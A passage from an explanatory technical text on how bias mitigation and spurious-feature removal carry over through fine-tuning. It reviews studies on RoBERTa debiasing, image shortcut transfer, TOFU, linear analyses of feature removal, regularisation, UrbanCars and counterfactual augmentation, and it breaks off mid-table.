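Robustness can partly survive training for another task, but it may disappear if relying on the misleading factor again helps the model fit the new training data. The hospital studies tested finished models on new data, but developers often continue training an existing model on a new task, which is called *fine-tuning*. This changes the model's parameters, so it can undo an earlier intervention.

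Suppose a researcher has trained a classifier to tell cows from camels without using the background, and now needs one for sheep and antelopes. The researcher can fine-tune the first classifier and hope that it still ignores backgrounds, or carry over only the knowledge that backgrounds mislead and intervene again while training on the new task.

### Debiasing a language model before fine-tuning

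Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the first option. Their models have an encoder $g$, which turns a text into a representation, and a head $h$, which turns the representation into a label. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the encoder and a head on the source task, with an extra loss that reduces bias.
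2. Discard the head and attach a new one.
3. Fine-tune the encoder and the new head on the target task with the ordinary loss.

They started from RoBERTa-base, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. One bias they studied is that hate speech classifiers treat the names of certain groups as signs of hate, so they often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim".

The first of their two debiasing losses is explanation regularisation. It measures the importance $\phi(w,x)$ of a word $w$ in a text $x$ as the change in the model's prediction when the word is removed, and penalises that importance for every word on a list $\mathcal{W}$:

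$$\min_{g,h}\;\; \ell_c + \alpha \sum_{w \,\in\, x \cap \mathcal{W}} \lVert\phi(w,x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For hate speech, the list held 25 group names and $\alpha$ was 0.03. If deleting "Muslim" changes the prediction by 2, the penalty is $0.03 \times 2^2 = 0.12$.

The second loss is adversarial training, with a second head $h_{\text{adv}}$ that predicts a sensitive attribute $a$, such as the writer's dialect:

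$$\min_{g,h}\;\max_{h_{\text{adv}}}\;\; \ell_c - \ell_{\text{adv}}\big(h_{\text{adv}}(g(x)),\,a\big).$$

Training adjusts the second head to reduce $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ and the encoder to increase it. Jin and colleagues used this loss for dialect and gender but not for group names, because the classifiers it produced for group names did not work.

### How much of the debiasing carried over

Jin and colleagues compared four ways of training a model for each target task. In the table, lower values are better. Each value in the hate speech rows is the sum of the gaps between the false-positive rate for each group name and the overall rate, measured on 77,000 sentences built from templates. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

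| Source and target | Target task only | Source first, no debiasing | Source first, with debiasing | Debiasing on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab to Stormfront | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 | 3.80 |
| Stormfront to Gab | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 | 4.20 |
| One half of Gab to the other | 21.50 | 17.67 | 10.02 | 4.82 |
| One half of the biographies to the other | 13.83 | 12.59 | 11.99 | 9.61 |
| Biographies to coreference | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 | Not reported |

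When the model was trained on Gab and then on Stormfront, the gap fell by 4.65. Training on Gab first without debiasing accounted for 3.25 of that. Debiasing added 1.40, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.5 between runs of the undebiased version. But when both datasets were halves of Gab, debiasing accounted for most of the reduction.

The gap on Stormfront's own test sentences barely changed, from 18.09 for the untreated model to 18.03 after debiased training on Gab. Debiasing on Stormfront directly reduced it to 13.43. Jin and colleagues consider this measure less reliable because it rests on far fewer sentences. The model debiased on Gab performed better on Stormfront, with an F1 score of 56.4, while direct debiasing lowered the score from 53.7 to 51.5.

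The last row of the table is an exception. The source task was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, and the target task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom or what a word such as "she" refers to. The measure of bias was the difference in F1 between sentences that match gender stereotypes about occupations and sentences that contradict them. Training on biographies increased this gap. With debiasing, the gap was smaller than after the same training without it, but still larger than in a model that skipped the source task.

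Results for dialect were mixed. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets in African American English, so Jin and colleagues measured the share of 20,000 such tweets that a model left unflagged. Adversarial training on one tweet collection, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on another, raised this share from 78.8% to 81.2%, whereas adversarial training on the second collection alone lowered it to 77.5%. But when they split the first collection in half, debiasing on one half and fine-tuning on the other left the share at 71.1%, below the untreated model's 73.6%.

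### Why fine-tuning may leave the debiasing in place

At the end of training with explanation regularisation, the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty cancel. Both gradients may be small, which means that the model classifies well without using the group names. If they are instead large and opposed, training on the classification loss will move the model back towards using the group names as soon as the penalty is removed.

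During fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues tracked the importance of group names and the gradient of that importance with respect to the encoder's parameters. In the debiased model, both started low and stayed low. This plausibly explains why some of the effect lasted, but they did not test whether the size of the gradient predicts success across tasks.

Freezing the encoder to preserve the effect gave inconsistent results. In the transfer from Gab to Stormfront, it raised the template gap from 6.86 to 8.24 and lowered the F1 score from 56.4 to 47.3. In the other direction, it reduced the gap from 12.23 to 7.82 but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less able to represent the new task, so the model relies more on simple spurious cues.

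Treating several biases in one source model was even less reliable. Training on Gab and a tweet collection together reduced both kinds of bias in later tasks. But when Stormfront replaced Gab in the training data, one version of the method left the template gap on Gab at 21.25, no better than the untreated model's 20.01.

### When debiasing before fine-tuning changes little

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found much less benefit from intervening earlier, before the general language model had learned any classification task. They also used RoBERTa, and their main intervention was SentenceDebias, the erasure method that had worked best in the multilingual tests. They then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from biographies or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

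Erasure reduced the bias that Steed and colleagues measured in the language model, but hardly changed the classifier. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise the biography of a surgeon who used "he" as that of a surgeon who used "she". The researchers had removed the pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier must have used other words that go with gender, such as "mother".

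They also fine-tuned models with random starting parameters, which could not have inherited any bias from pretraining (the earlier training on general text). The disparities across the 28 occupations followed nearly the same pattern as in the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93, so the biographies alone were enough to teach the model which occupations to associate with which gender. The correlation does not prove that the disparities stayed the same size, because it could also be high if they all shrank by the same proportion.

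A regression analysis supported this. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct classifications for "she" to those for "he", while a large reduction in the language model's own bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Even when Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's disparities kept almost the same pattern. They point out that resampling changes how often words occur together but not the sentences around them.

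The toxicity task shows that pretraining can matter when the target data contain no evidence about a factor. Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim", from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's pattern of false alarms across these terms still correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern. For a model without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. The pretrained model's associations with these words evidently came from pretraining, and the fine-tuning data contained nothing to change them.

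### What fine-tuning does to a factor that it never sees

A short calculation in Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explains how an old association can survive. Consider a linear classifier with weights $w$. For an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1), one step of training changes the weights to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

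where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Each step adds or subtracts a multiple of the example itself. If a direction $v$ is absent from all the target examples, so that $v^\top x_i = 0$ for each of them, then $v^\top w_{\text{new}} = v^\top w$. The classifier's sensitivity to that direction stays the same however long the training lasts.

For example, suppose a cow detector has a weight of 3 on a watermark. What happens next depends on the target pictures:

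- If none of them has a watermark, the weight stays at 3, and a watermark that appears later will still raise the score.
- If watermarks are equally common with and without cows, and unrelated to the other cues, training tends to lower the weight towards zero.
- If watermarks mostly appear on cow pictures, training has a reason to keep the weight or raise it.

The same reasoning applies to a successful intervention. If source training had reduced the weight to zero, the weight would stay at zero in the first case and tend to stay there in the second, but later training would probably raise it again in the third. Deep networks are more complicated because their features overlap, so a change made for one purpose can affect others.

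Salman and colleagues tested this with image networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network on the altered collection. They then adapted the network to other tasks using training pictures without the square. They measured how often adding the square turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, and compared this rate with that of a network trained on the unaltered ImageNet.

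The square still caused errors in the new tasks. The effect was strong after retraining only the last layer and weaker after fine-tuning the whole network. It hardly depended on how many source pictures had contained the square. Most of these experiments used ResNet-18. The other architectures tested were more resistant when the whole network was fine-tuned, so the main results may overstate the problem.

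Next, they placed the square at random on pictures of every class in the target data, so it no longer predicted the class. Fine-tuning the whole network then removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not remove it completely.

### Balanced target data may not be enough

Balancing the target data worked less well for gender, a natural factor. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones using CelebA pictures in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on pictures with equal numbers of old and young men and women. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, the final model was more sensitive to gender than one whose source data was balanced.

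The results for gender and the yellow square may differ because gender is harder to separate from the rest of the picture. A network can ignore a square in the corner without changing how it processes a face. But gender affects many of the same features as age, such as hair and skin, so correcting one may require relearning the other. Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also looked for biases they had not created. In ImageNet, a yellow circle is a strong sign of a tennis ball. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, has no tennis ball class. Yet when they added yellow circles to CIFAR-10 test pictures, the predictions of a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 shifted heavily towards certain classes. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was hardly affected. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the square, because the two networks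 differ in all their earlier training. A network pretrained on ImageNet without its tennis balls would have been a better control.

### Carrying over the knowledge instead of the model

TOFU, the method of Bao and colleagues, carries over what the source task reveals about the unreliable factor and then trains a new model. It needs at least two source environments in which the factor's link with the label differs in strength. The target task needs only examples and labels. With cows and camels as the source task and sheep and antelopes as the target, the procedure is as follows:

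1. Train a separate cow–camel classifier in each source environment.
2. Apply each classifier to the other environment. For each label, separate the pictures it got right from those it got wrong. The two sets should differ in their backgrounds.
3. Train a representation $f_{\mathcal{Z}}$ that places pictures with similar backgrounds close together, using these divisions.
4. Apply $f_{\mathcal{Z}}$ to the target pictures and cluster the sheep and the antelopes separately. The clusters should correspond to backgrounds.
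5. Train the sheep–antelope classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The third step uses a triplet loss. It takes three batches of pictures with the same label, two from those the classifier got right ($X_1$ and $X_2$) and one from those it got wrong ($X_3$). With $\bar{f}_{\mathcal{Z}}$ for the average representation of a batch, the loss is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\;\; \delta + \lVert \bar{f}_{\mathcal{Z}}(X_1) - \bar{f}_{\mathcal{Z}}(X_2)\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar{f}_{\mathcal{Z}}(X_1) - \bar{f}_{\mathcal{Z}}(X_3)\rVert^2\Big).$$

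The loss is zero once the squared distance between the right and wrong batches exceeds the squared distance between the two right batches by a margin $\delta$, which Bao and colleagues set to 0.3. If the two right batches are separated by a squared distance of 0.1 and the right and wrong batches by 0.2, the loss is 0.2, and training pushes the right and wrong batches further apart.

When Bao and colleagues ignored the labels in this step instead of comparing pictures with the same label, accuracy on one pair of digit tasks fell from 69.1% to 19.2%.

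### The treated model against the transferred knowledge

Bao and colleagues compared TOFU with ways of carrying over a robust source model, using 12 pairs of tasks from four datasets. The misleading factor was colour for the digit tasks, an artificial word added to each review for the beer tasks, mentions of breast cancer in research abstracts for the medical tasks, and the background for the bird tasks. The table gives average accuracy on the target task for each dataset, calculated from the individual results. "Reused" means they froze the robust source model's representation and trained only a new classifier on top. The oracle is group DRO with the true groups.

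| Dataset | Task pairs | ERM | Reused | Fine-tuned | TOFU | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 2 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 68% | 68% |
| Beer reviews | 6 | 55% | 29% | 56% | 77% | 77% |
| Medical abstracts | 2 | 75% | 68% | 76% | 81% | 82% |
| Birds | 2 | 78% | 91% | 80% | 96% | 96% |

Over all 12 pairs, mean accuracy was 55.2% for ERM, 43.7% for the reused representation, 55.8% for fine-tuning, 79.3% for TOFU and 79.6% for the oracle.

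A robust model can pass on a bias that it does not use, as happened with the digits. The source model scored 70.9% on odd digits even though colour was misleading in the test data. When Bao and colleagues reused its representation for even digits, accuracy was 14.4%. The source model's last layer did not use colour, but the representation still contained it. In the new training data, colour predicted the labels better than the digit's shape did, so the new classifier used colour.

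Reuse has a second problem in the beer reviews. Different words describe a beer's look and its taste, so a representation made for one may contain little that is useful for the other. The artificial word agreed with the label in 80% of the target training reviews but only 10% of the test reviews. A classifier that used only this word would therefore score 10%, and one of the reused representations scored 14.0%. The low average for reuse thus reflects both missing features and a surviving bias.

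On the bird pictures, the reused representation did much better than ERM. Bao and colleagues attribute this to simple visual features, such as edges, that help with many image tasks. The treated model can therefore be worth reusing when the new task needs the same features as the old one.

TOFU had one advantage besides its groups. Bao and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on the worst cluster in the validation data, but used average accuracy to choose settings for ERM and the carried-over models. Average accuracy favors models that use the spurious cue, because the validation data had the same spurious link as the training data. Some of TOFU's lead may come from this difference, and a fairer comparison would select every model by its worst accuracy on the same clusters.

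### When nobody has named the factor

Bao and colleagues also tested a more realistic case with CelebA. The source task was to detect eyeglasses, using two environments split by age, and the target task was to recognise blond hair. For the target task, the model trained only on faces that annotators had not marked as young. They then measured worst-group accuracy for 38 other attributes that had not been given to the method.

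| Method | Worst-group accuracy, averaged over 38 attributes |
|---|---|
| ERM | 61.0% |
| Best of the other methods | 66.8% |
| TOFU | 84.9% |

The best of the other methods fine-tuned a source model that had learned similar representations for both age groups. TOFU's clusters separated men from women better than the groups from EIIL, which infers environments from the target data alone. The share of men differed by 14 percentage points between TOFU's clusters and by 2 between EIIL's groups.

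All of this assumes that the source and target tasks share the same unreliable factors. Bao and colleagues state that TOFU does not apply when the biases are completely different. They tested partial overlap using digits in three colours, where each source task involved only two of them:

| Source tasks available to TOFU | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pair of colours | 50–58% |
| Two pairs of colours | about 53% |
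| All three pairs | 72.3% |
| Oracle, for comparison | 72.7% |

ERM scored 26.8% on this target, so incomplete knowledge still helped. A second source task brought no further gain. If one task requires distinguishing red from blue and another requires distinguishing red from green, neither trains the representation to separate blue from green. The researcher would have to know which values of the factor occur in the target to tell whether the source tasks cover them all.

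These experiments changed the task but kept the same kind of data, such as digits for both tasks. If the target pictures also came from another camera or region, the representation $f_{\mathcal{Z}}$ might not capture the factor. Bao and colleagues suggest aligning the representation across domains with adversarial training, but leave this to future work.

### Why the studies differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how useful the factor is for predicting labels in the target training data. In the digit experiments, colour was the best predictor available, and fine-tuning a robust model gave the same result as starting without one. In the toxicity experiment with the identity terms removed, training neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of those terms, and the old pattern remained.

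The biographies allow a closer comparison between Jin and colleagues and Steed and colleagues, because both studies used the same source of data. Many occupations in that data are mostly male or mostly female, so gender helps predict the label. Debiasing on one half and fine-tuning on the other reduced the gap by only 0.6 points more than the same training without debiasing. The two studies largely agree on this task, and Steed and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of Jin and colleagues, since both found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

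The two studies also intervened at different stages. Jin and colleagues changed how a model used group names while it learned to detect hate speech, and most of their target tasks were similar to that one. Steed and colleagues removed directions from a general language model before it had learned to classify anything. A classifier trained afterwards could still learn the association from other words in the new data.

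The strength of the reward does not explain every result. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the spurious link was about equally strong for the medical abstracts and the birds, yet reusing the robust representation hurt on the abstracts and helped on the birds. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns in the biographies to different degrees, the pretrained model's disparities stayed fairly stable, which counts against this explanation for that task. One could test the explanation further by fine-tuning one treated and one untreated model on three versions of a target dataset, where the factor agrees with the label in 50%, 70% and 90% of examples.

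Debiasing on the target task was usually the most effective option when the necessary annotations existed, and adding earlier debiasing did not reliably improve the result. Doing both lowered the template gap from 4.20 to 3.36 for Gab but raised it from 3.80 to 4.53 for Stormfront. These figures come from RoBERTa-base, which is far smaller than current language models, and the image results come from similarly small networks. The results also concern fine-tuning, so they do not show what happens when a developer gives a large model a new task through written instructions without changing its parameters.

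## Can removing one factor make a model rely more on others?

Removing one factor can make a model rely more on others, even when the removal works perfectly. In the constructed watermark example, the classifier used one cue at a time and switched to the next best when that cue was removed. Real models use many cues at once, so removing one changes how much weight the others get. This can help or harm the model, depending on which cues are left and how well they predict the label in the target domain.

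### How a linear model spreads its weight

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analyses a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from core features $z$. The core features determine both the outcome, $y = \theta^{\star\top} z$, and the spurious feature, $s = \beta^{\star\top} z$, without noise. Removing the spurious feature can reduce accuracy even though it adds no information beyond $z$.

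Removing a factor can hurt because the model has more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent tends towards the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Dividing a weight of 2 equally between two features reduces this sum from 4 to 2. The model therefore spreads its weight over features that agree in the training data.

One of Khani and Liang's examples has three core features and two spurious ones:

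$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3.$$

The only training example has $z = (1, 0, 0)$, so $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and $y = 2$. Any weights on $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ that add up to 2 fit it, and equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. But a weight on $s_1$ is also an implied weight on $z_2$, and the training example contains no information about $z_2$. The table shows these implied weights, which should all be 2, and the squared error on examples in which $z_2$ or $z_3$ is the only entry of $z$ equal to 1.

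| Features in the model | Weights on $z_1$, $s_1$, $s_2$ | Implied weights on $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ | Error when $z_2$ is 1 | Error when $z_3$ is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2, −2, −2 | 16 | 16 |
| Core and $s_1$ | 1, 1, none | 2, −3, 0 | 25 | 4 |
| Core only | 2, none, none | 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing $s_2$ raises the weight on $s_1$ from 2/3 to 1. The model improves on examples where $z_3$ varies and gets worse on examples where $z_2$ varies. If the two kinds of example are equally common, the average error falls from 16 to 14.5, which hides the increase in error where $z_2$ varies. The weight on $s_1$ rises because the two spurious features agree in the training data and the model had divided weight between them. If they had been unrelated there, removing one would not have changed the weight on the other.

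### When removal helps and when it hurts

Removing the only spurious feature can also increase error. Suppose that $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, that $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, and that the only training example is $z = (1, 0)$. The implied weight on $z_2$ is $\alpha$ with $s$ in the model and 0 without it. The correct weight is 2, and the model with $s$ is exactly right when $\alpha = 2$. Removing $s$ increases the error on $z_2$ if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and reduces it if $\alpha$ is negative or above 4.

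For the general case, let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover. The weight on the spurious feature is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{(\Pi\beta^\star)\cdot(\Pi\theta^\star)}{1+\lVert\Pi\beta^\star\rVert^2}.$$

The models with and without $s$ make the same predictions in the covered directions. In the others, the model without $s$ has a weight of zero and the model with $s$ has weights of $\hat{w}\beta^\star$. Which is better depends on how much the target data vary in those directions. With $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ for the target data, or for one group in them, define

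$$c = \beta^{\star\top}(I-\Pi)\,\Sigma\,(I-\Pi)\,\theta^\star, \qquad b = \beta^{\star\top}(I-\Pi)\,\Sigma\,(I-\Pi)\,\beta^\star.$$

Removal increases the error exactly when $\hat{w}$ and $c$ have the same sign and $|\hat{w}| < 2|c|/b$. The signs match if the spurious feature is related to the outcome in the same direction in the covered and uncovered parts of the data. The second condition excludes weights that are too large, because the best weight is $c/b$ and a weight more than twice that gives a higher error than a weight of zero.

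This condition depends on the core features as well as on $s$ and $y$. Khani and Liang prove that two target datasets can have identical values of $s$ and $y$ and still differ in whether removal helps. Balancing the data so that the spurious feature is independent of the label in both source and target therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the feature will reduce error. Removal does always reduce error when someone changes $s$ alone, in the most harmful way within fixed limits.

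### Lipstick, earrings and hair colour

Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The networks received the photograph and, as a separate input, whether the person was wearing earrings. Removing the earrings input lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both.

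The test with two spurious features compared a network given both hair colour and earrings as separate inputs with a network given only earrings. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of predictions that stay correct whichever value the earrings input takes.

| Extra inputs | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy with earrings but no lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour and earrings | 83.9% | 68.5% | 37.0% |
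| Earrings only | 83.5% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Removing hair colour made the network more sensitive to earrings, as the linear analysis predicts. The published table calls the second input "necklace", but its figures match those of the earrings model. The effect was consistent over 50 runs but small, with a loss of 1.8 points in robust accuracy. Hair remained visible in the photographs, so the experiment removed only the annotation of hair colour.

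More training data should weaken the effect, because it leaves fewer directions uncovered. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the number of examples grew.

Khani and Liang also propose recovering the lost accuracy by using the model with the spurious feature to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then training a second model without that feature to reproduce those labels. On CelebA, this brought average accuracy back to 83.2% and kept accuracy at 58.7% for people with earrings but no lipstick. On toxic comments, accuracy rose less, from 89.0% to 89.6%, while the model that used the identity terms reached 90.1%.

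### When a penalty increases reliance on a shortcut

Developers often add a penalty to the training loss to keep a model's weights small. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. An L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested whether such penalties reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts.

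Their linear model has three kinds of input: known causes of the outcome, unknown causes, and shortcuts. The L1 and L2 penalties apply only to the unknown causes and the shortcuts, because nobody can tell those two apart.

In a constructed example, the outcome is $U_1 + U_2$, the sum of two unknown causes, and a shortcut $S$ equals the same sum in the training data. Predicting the outcome from the two causes gives an L1 penalty of 2, while predicting it from the shortcut alone gives a penalty of 1, so a model trained with the L1 penalty puts all its weight on the shortcut. With an L2 penalty, the model gives the shortcut a weight of 2/3 and each cause a weight of 1/3. If the shortcut is random in the target domain, the L1 model uses nothing that predicts the outcome there.

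Simulations by Hong and colleagues followed this pattern. When the shortcut was correlated only with known causes, every penalty reduced the model's reliance on it. When it was also correlated with unknown causes, L1, L2 and a method that combines them increased that reliance. The exception was causal effect regularisation, which penalises each input more heavily the smaller its estimated effect on the outcome. But the researchers had set the estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the method did not have to identify the shortcut from the data.

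The L2 result conflicts with a proposition in the same paper that an L2 penalty cannot increase a shortcut's weight. The proof shows that the penalty shrinks the weights on certain combinations of inputs, but then applies this result to each input separately. For example, if the outcome equals $U$ and the shortcut is a slightly noisy copy of $U$, training without a penalty gives the shortcut no weight, but adding an L2 penalty moves some weight onto it.

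Hong and colleagues also tested ten shortcuts at once in a model that predicts how long patients stay in intensive care. They combined 19 real clinical variables with ten artificial ones, the shortcuts, which were highly correlated with length of stay in the training data and random in the test data. The shortcuts were difficult to remove with the penalties, which they attribute to the strong correlation with length of stay. The experiment doesn't show whether reliance moved from one shortcut to another, because they did not remove the shortcuts one at a time.

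### Two shortcuts in one picture

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset for that purpose. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object to the right of the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

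In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%. The test pictures contain all combinations equally often.

The table converts the reported accuracy gaps into accuracies. "Ordinary" accuracy weights each combination by its frequency in training. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the average accuracy when all combinations are equally common, as in a target where neither cue is informative. Subsampling discards pictures from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.

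| Method and the cue it has labels for | Ordinary | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Neither cue informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 74% |
| Group DRO, background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 75% |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 74% |
| Subsampling, background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 75% |
| Subsampling, object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% | 64% |
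| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% | 84% |

ERM does fairly well when only one cue is misleading, because the other still predicts the right answer. Group DRO with background labels makes the model more accurate when the background is misleading but less accurate when the object is misleading. With the background balanced, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so it is the easiest useful cue left.

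The intervention does more than exchange one cue for another, because it also raises accuracy from 28.4% to 39.5% when both cues mislead. A researcher who looked only at this worst group would miss the greater reliance on the object. In a target where neither cue is informative, group DRO with labels for one cue gains almost nothing over ERM, and subsampling by object is about ten points worse. Another method, which uses background labels to learn separate outputs for each background, reaches 83% in the same calculation, so labels for only one cue can be enough for a real gain.

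### Methods that do not use shortcut labels

Methods that infer the misleading groups had the same problem. EIIL builds environments from the mistakes of a reference model. When Li and colleagues trained the reference model for one pass through the data, EIIL reduced reliance on the background, but accuracy when the object was misleading fell to 70.8%. When they trained it for two passes, accuracy was 88.7% when the object was misleading but only 74.0% when the background was.

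This happens because ERM picks up the two cues at different times. After one pass, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. A reference model taken from one point in training therefore reveals one cue better than the other.

General-purpose augmentation can also have this effect. CutMix, which pastes a patch from one training picture into another, raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.8% when the object is misleading, but lowered it from 82.3% to 51.6% when the background is misleading.

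### Watermarks in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, apparently the name of a carton factory or its contact person. No carton picture in the validation set has one. To test whether models relied on the watermark, Li and colleagues overlaid a similar transparent one on every validation picture and named the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across all the models they tested, including large ones trained on billions of web images, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

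They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at one shortcut. Replacing image textures reduced the accuracy lost on stylised images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But it increased the amount a watermark raises accuracy on cartons from 30 to 36 points, and the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

These side effects are much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a six-point difference for cartons amounts to three pictures. The loss of accuracy from watermarks across all classes is a more reliable measure, and it changed by only half a point.

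### A separate last layer for each shortcut

One augmentation can make another shortcut more prominent. For example, changing a picture's texture can leave the watermark standing out more clearly. Li and colleagues therefore propose to keep the augmentations apart, in a method they call Last Layer Ensemble:

1. Choose an augmentation for each known shortcut, such as a new background or an added watermark.
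2. Train a separate last layer on the pictures from each augmentation, and one on the original pictures. All of them share the rest of the network.
3. Train another classifier to recognise which augmentation a picture has had. For a new picture, use its output to decide how much weight each last layer gets.

On UrbanCars, this method was 94.6% accurate when the background was misleading, 94.0% when the object was and 90.8% when both were. On ImageNet, it reduced the model's reliance on watermarks, texture and background at the same time. When Li and colleagues replaced the third step with a simple average of the last layers, a watermark lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for the full method.

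Using the method requires knowing the number and type of shortcuts, but not a label on each picture. Its tests also favour it, because the changes in the test pictures are of kinds already present in training. The classifier in the third step might not recognise a shortcut that looks different in the target, as with the unfamiliar rulers in the skin-lesion collections.

### Editing examples to flip the label

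All these interventions act on the misleading factor, whereas *counterfactually augmented data* changes the features that ought to matter. People make the smallest edit to an example that changes its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. The features they leave unchanged now appear with both labels, so they no longer predict either one. In principle, this removes spurious features without anyone having to name them.

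But people also leave reliable features unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) illustrates this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The premise says that a lady's two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "the two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, until an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" appears in both versions, so in this pair it looks as uninformative as a spurious word. A model trained on many such pairs may attend to verbs and miss the wrong number in "the three children".

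### How much of the reliable signal must people edit?

Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with the same kind of normally distributed features that Rosenfeld and colleagues used. The reliable features have mean $y\mu_r$ and the spurious ones $y\mu_s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. People edit only some of the reliable features, which have mean $y\mu_{r1}$. All features have a variance of 1, and $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$, so $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ is the share of the reliable signal that people edit.

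In the target, the spurious features are unrelated to the label. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that uses all the reliable features and no spurious ones. A model trained without edits has an error of 1/6. Joshi and He's proposition states that training with edits gives a larger error if

$$a < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

This threshold appears to be too high. The proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited reliable features, which exists because both depend on the label. With that term included, the error after training with edits is

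$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)},$$

which is larger than 1/6 only if $a < 0.5$. If people edit 60% of the reliable signal, for example, the error is 0.125, so the edits help, although the published threshold implies that they hurt. The qualitative conclusion survives, since editing only a small part of the reliable signal can be worse than editing nothing.

The threshold also depends on the target domain. If the spurious link reverses there instead of vanishing, the unedited model has an error of 7/18, or about 0.39, by the same calculation. Editing then helps if it covers more than an eighth of the reliable signal. An incomplete edit is therefore more worthwhile when the spurious features cause more error in the target domain.

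### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Joshi and He tested the argument with human edits to examples from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited examples of a single type. The baseline used 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

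| Training data | Word substitution | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.16% | 74.94% | 76.77% | 74.36% | 69.25% | 65.76% |
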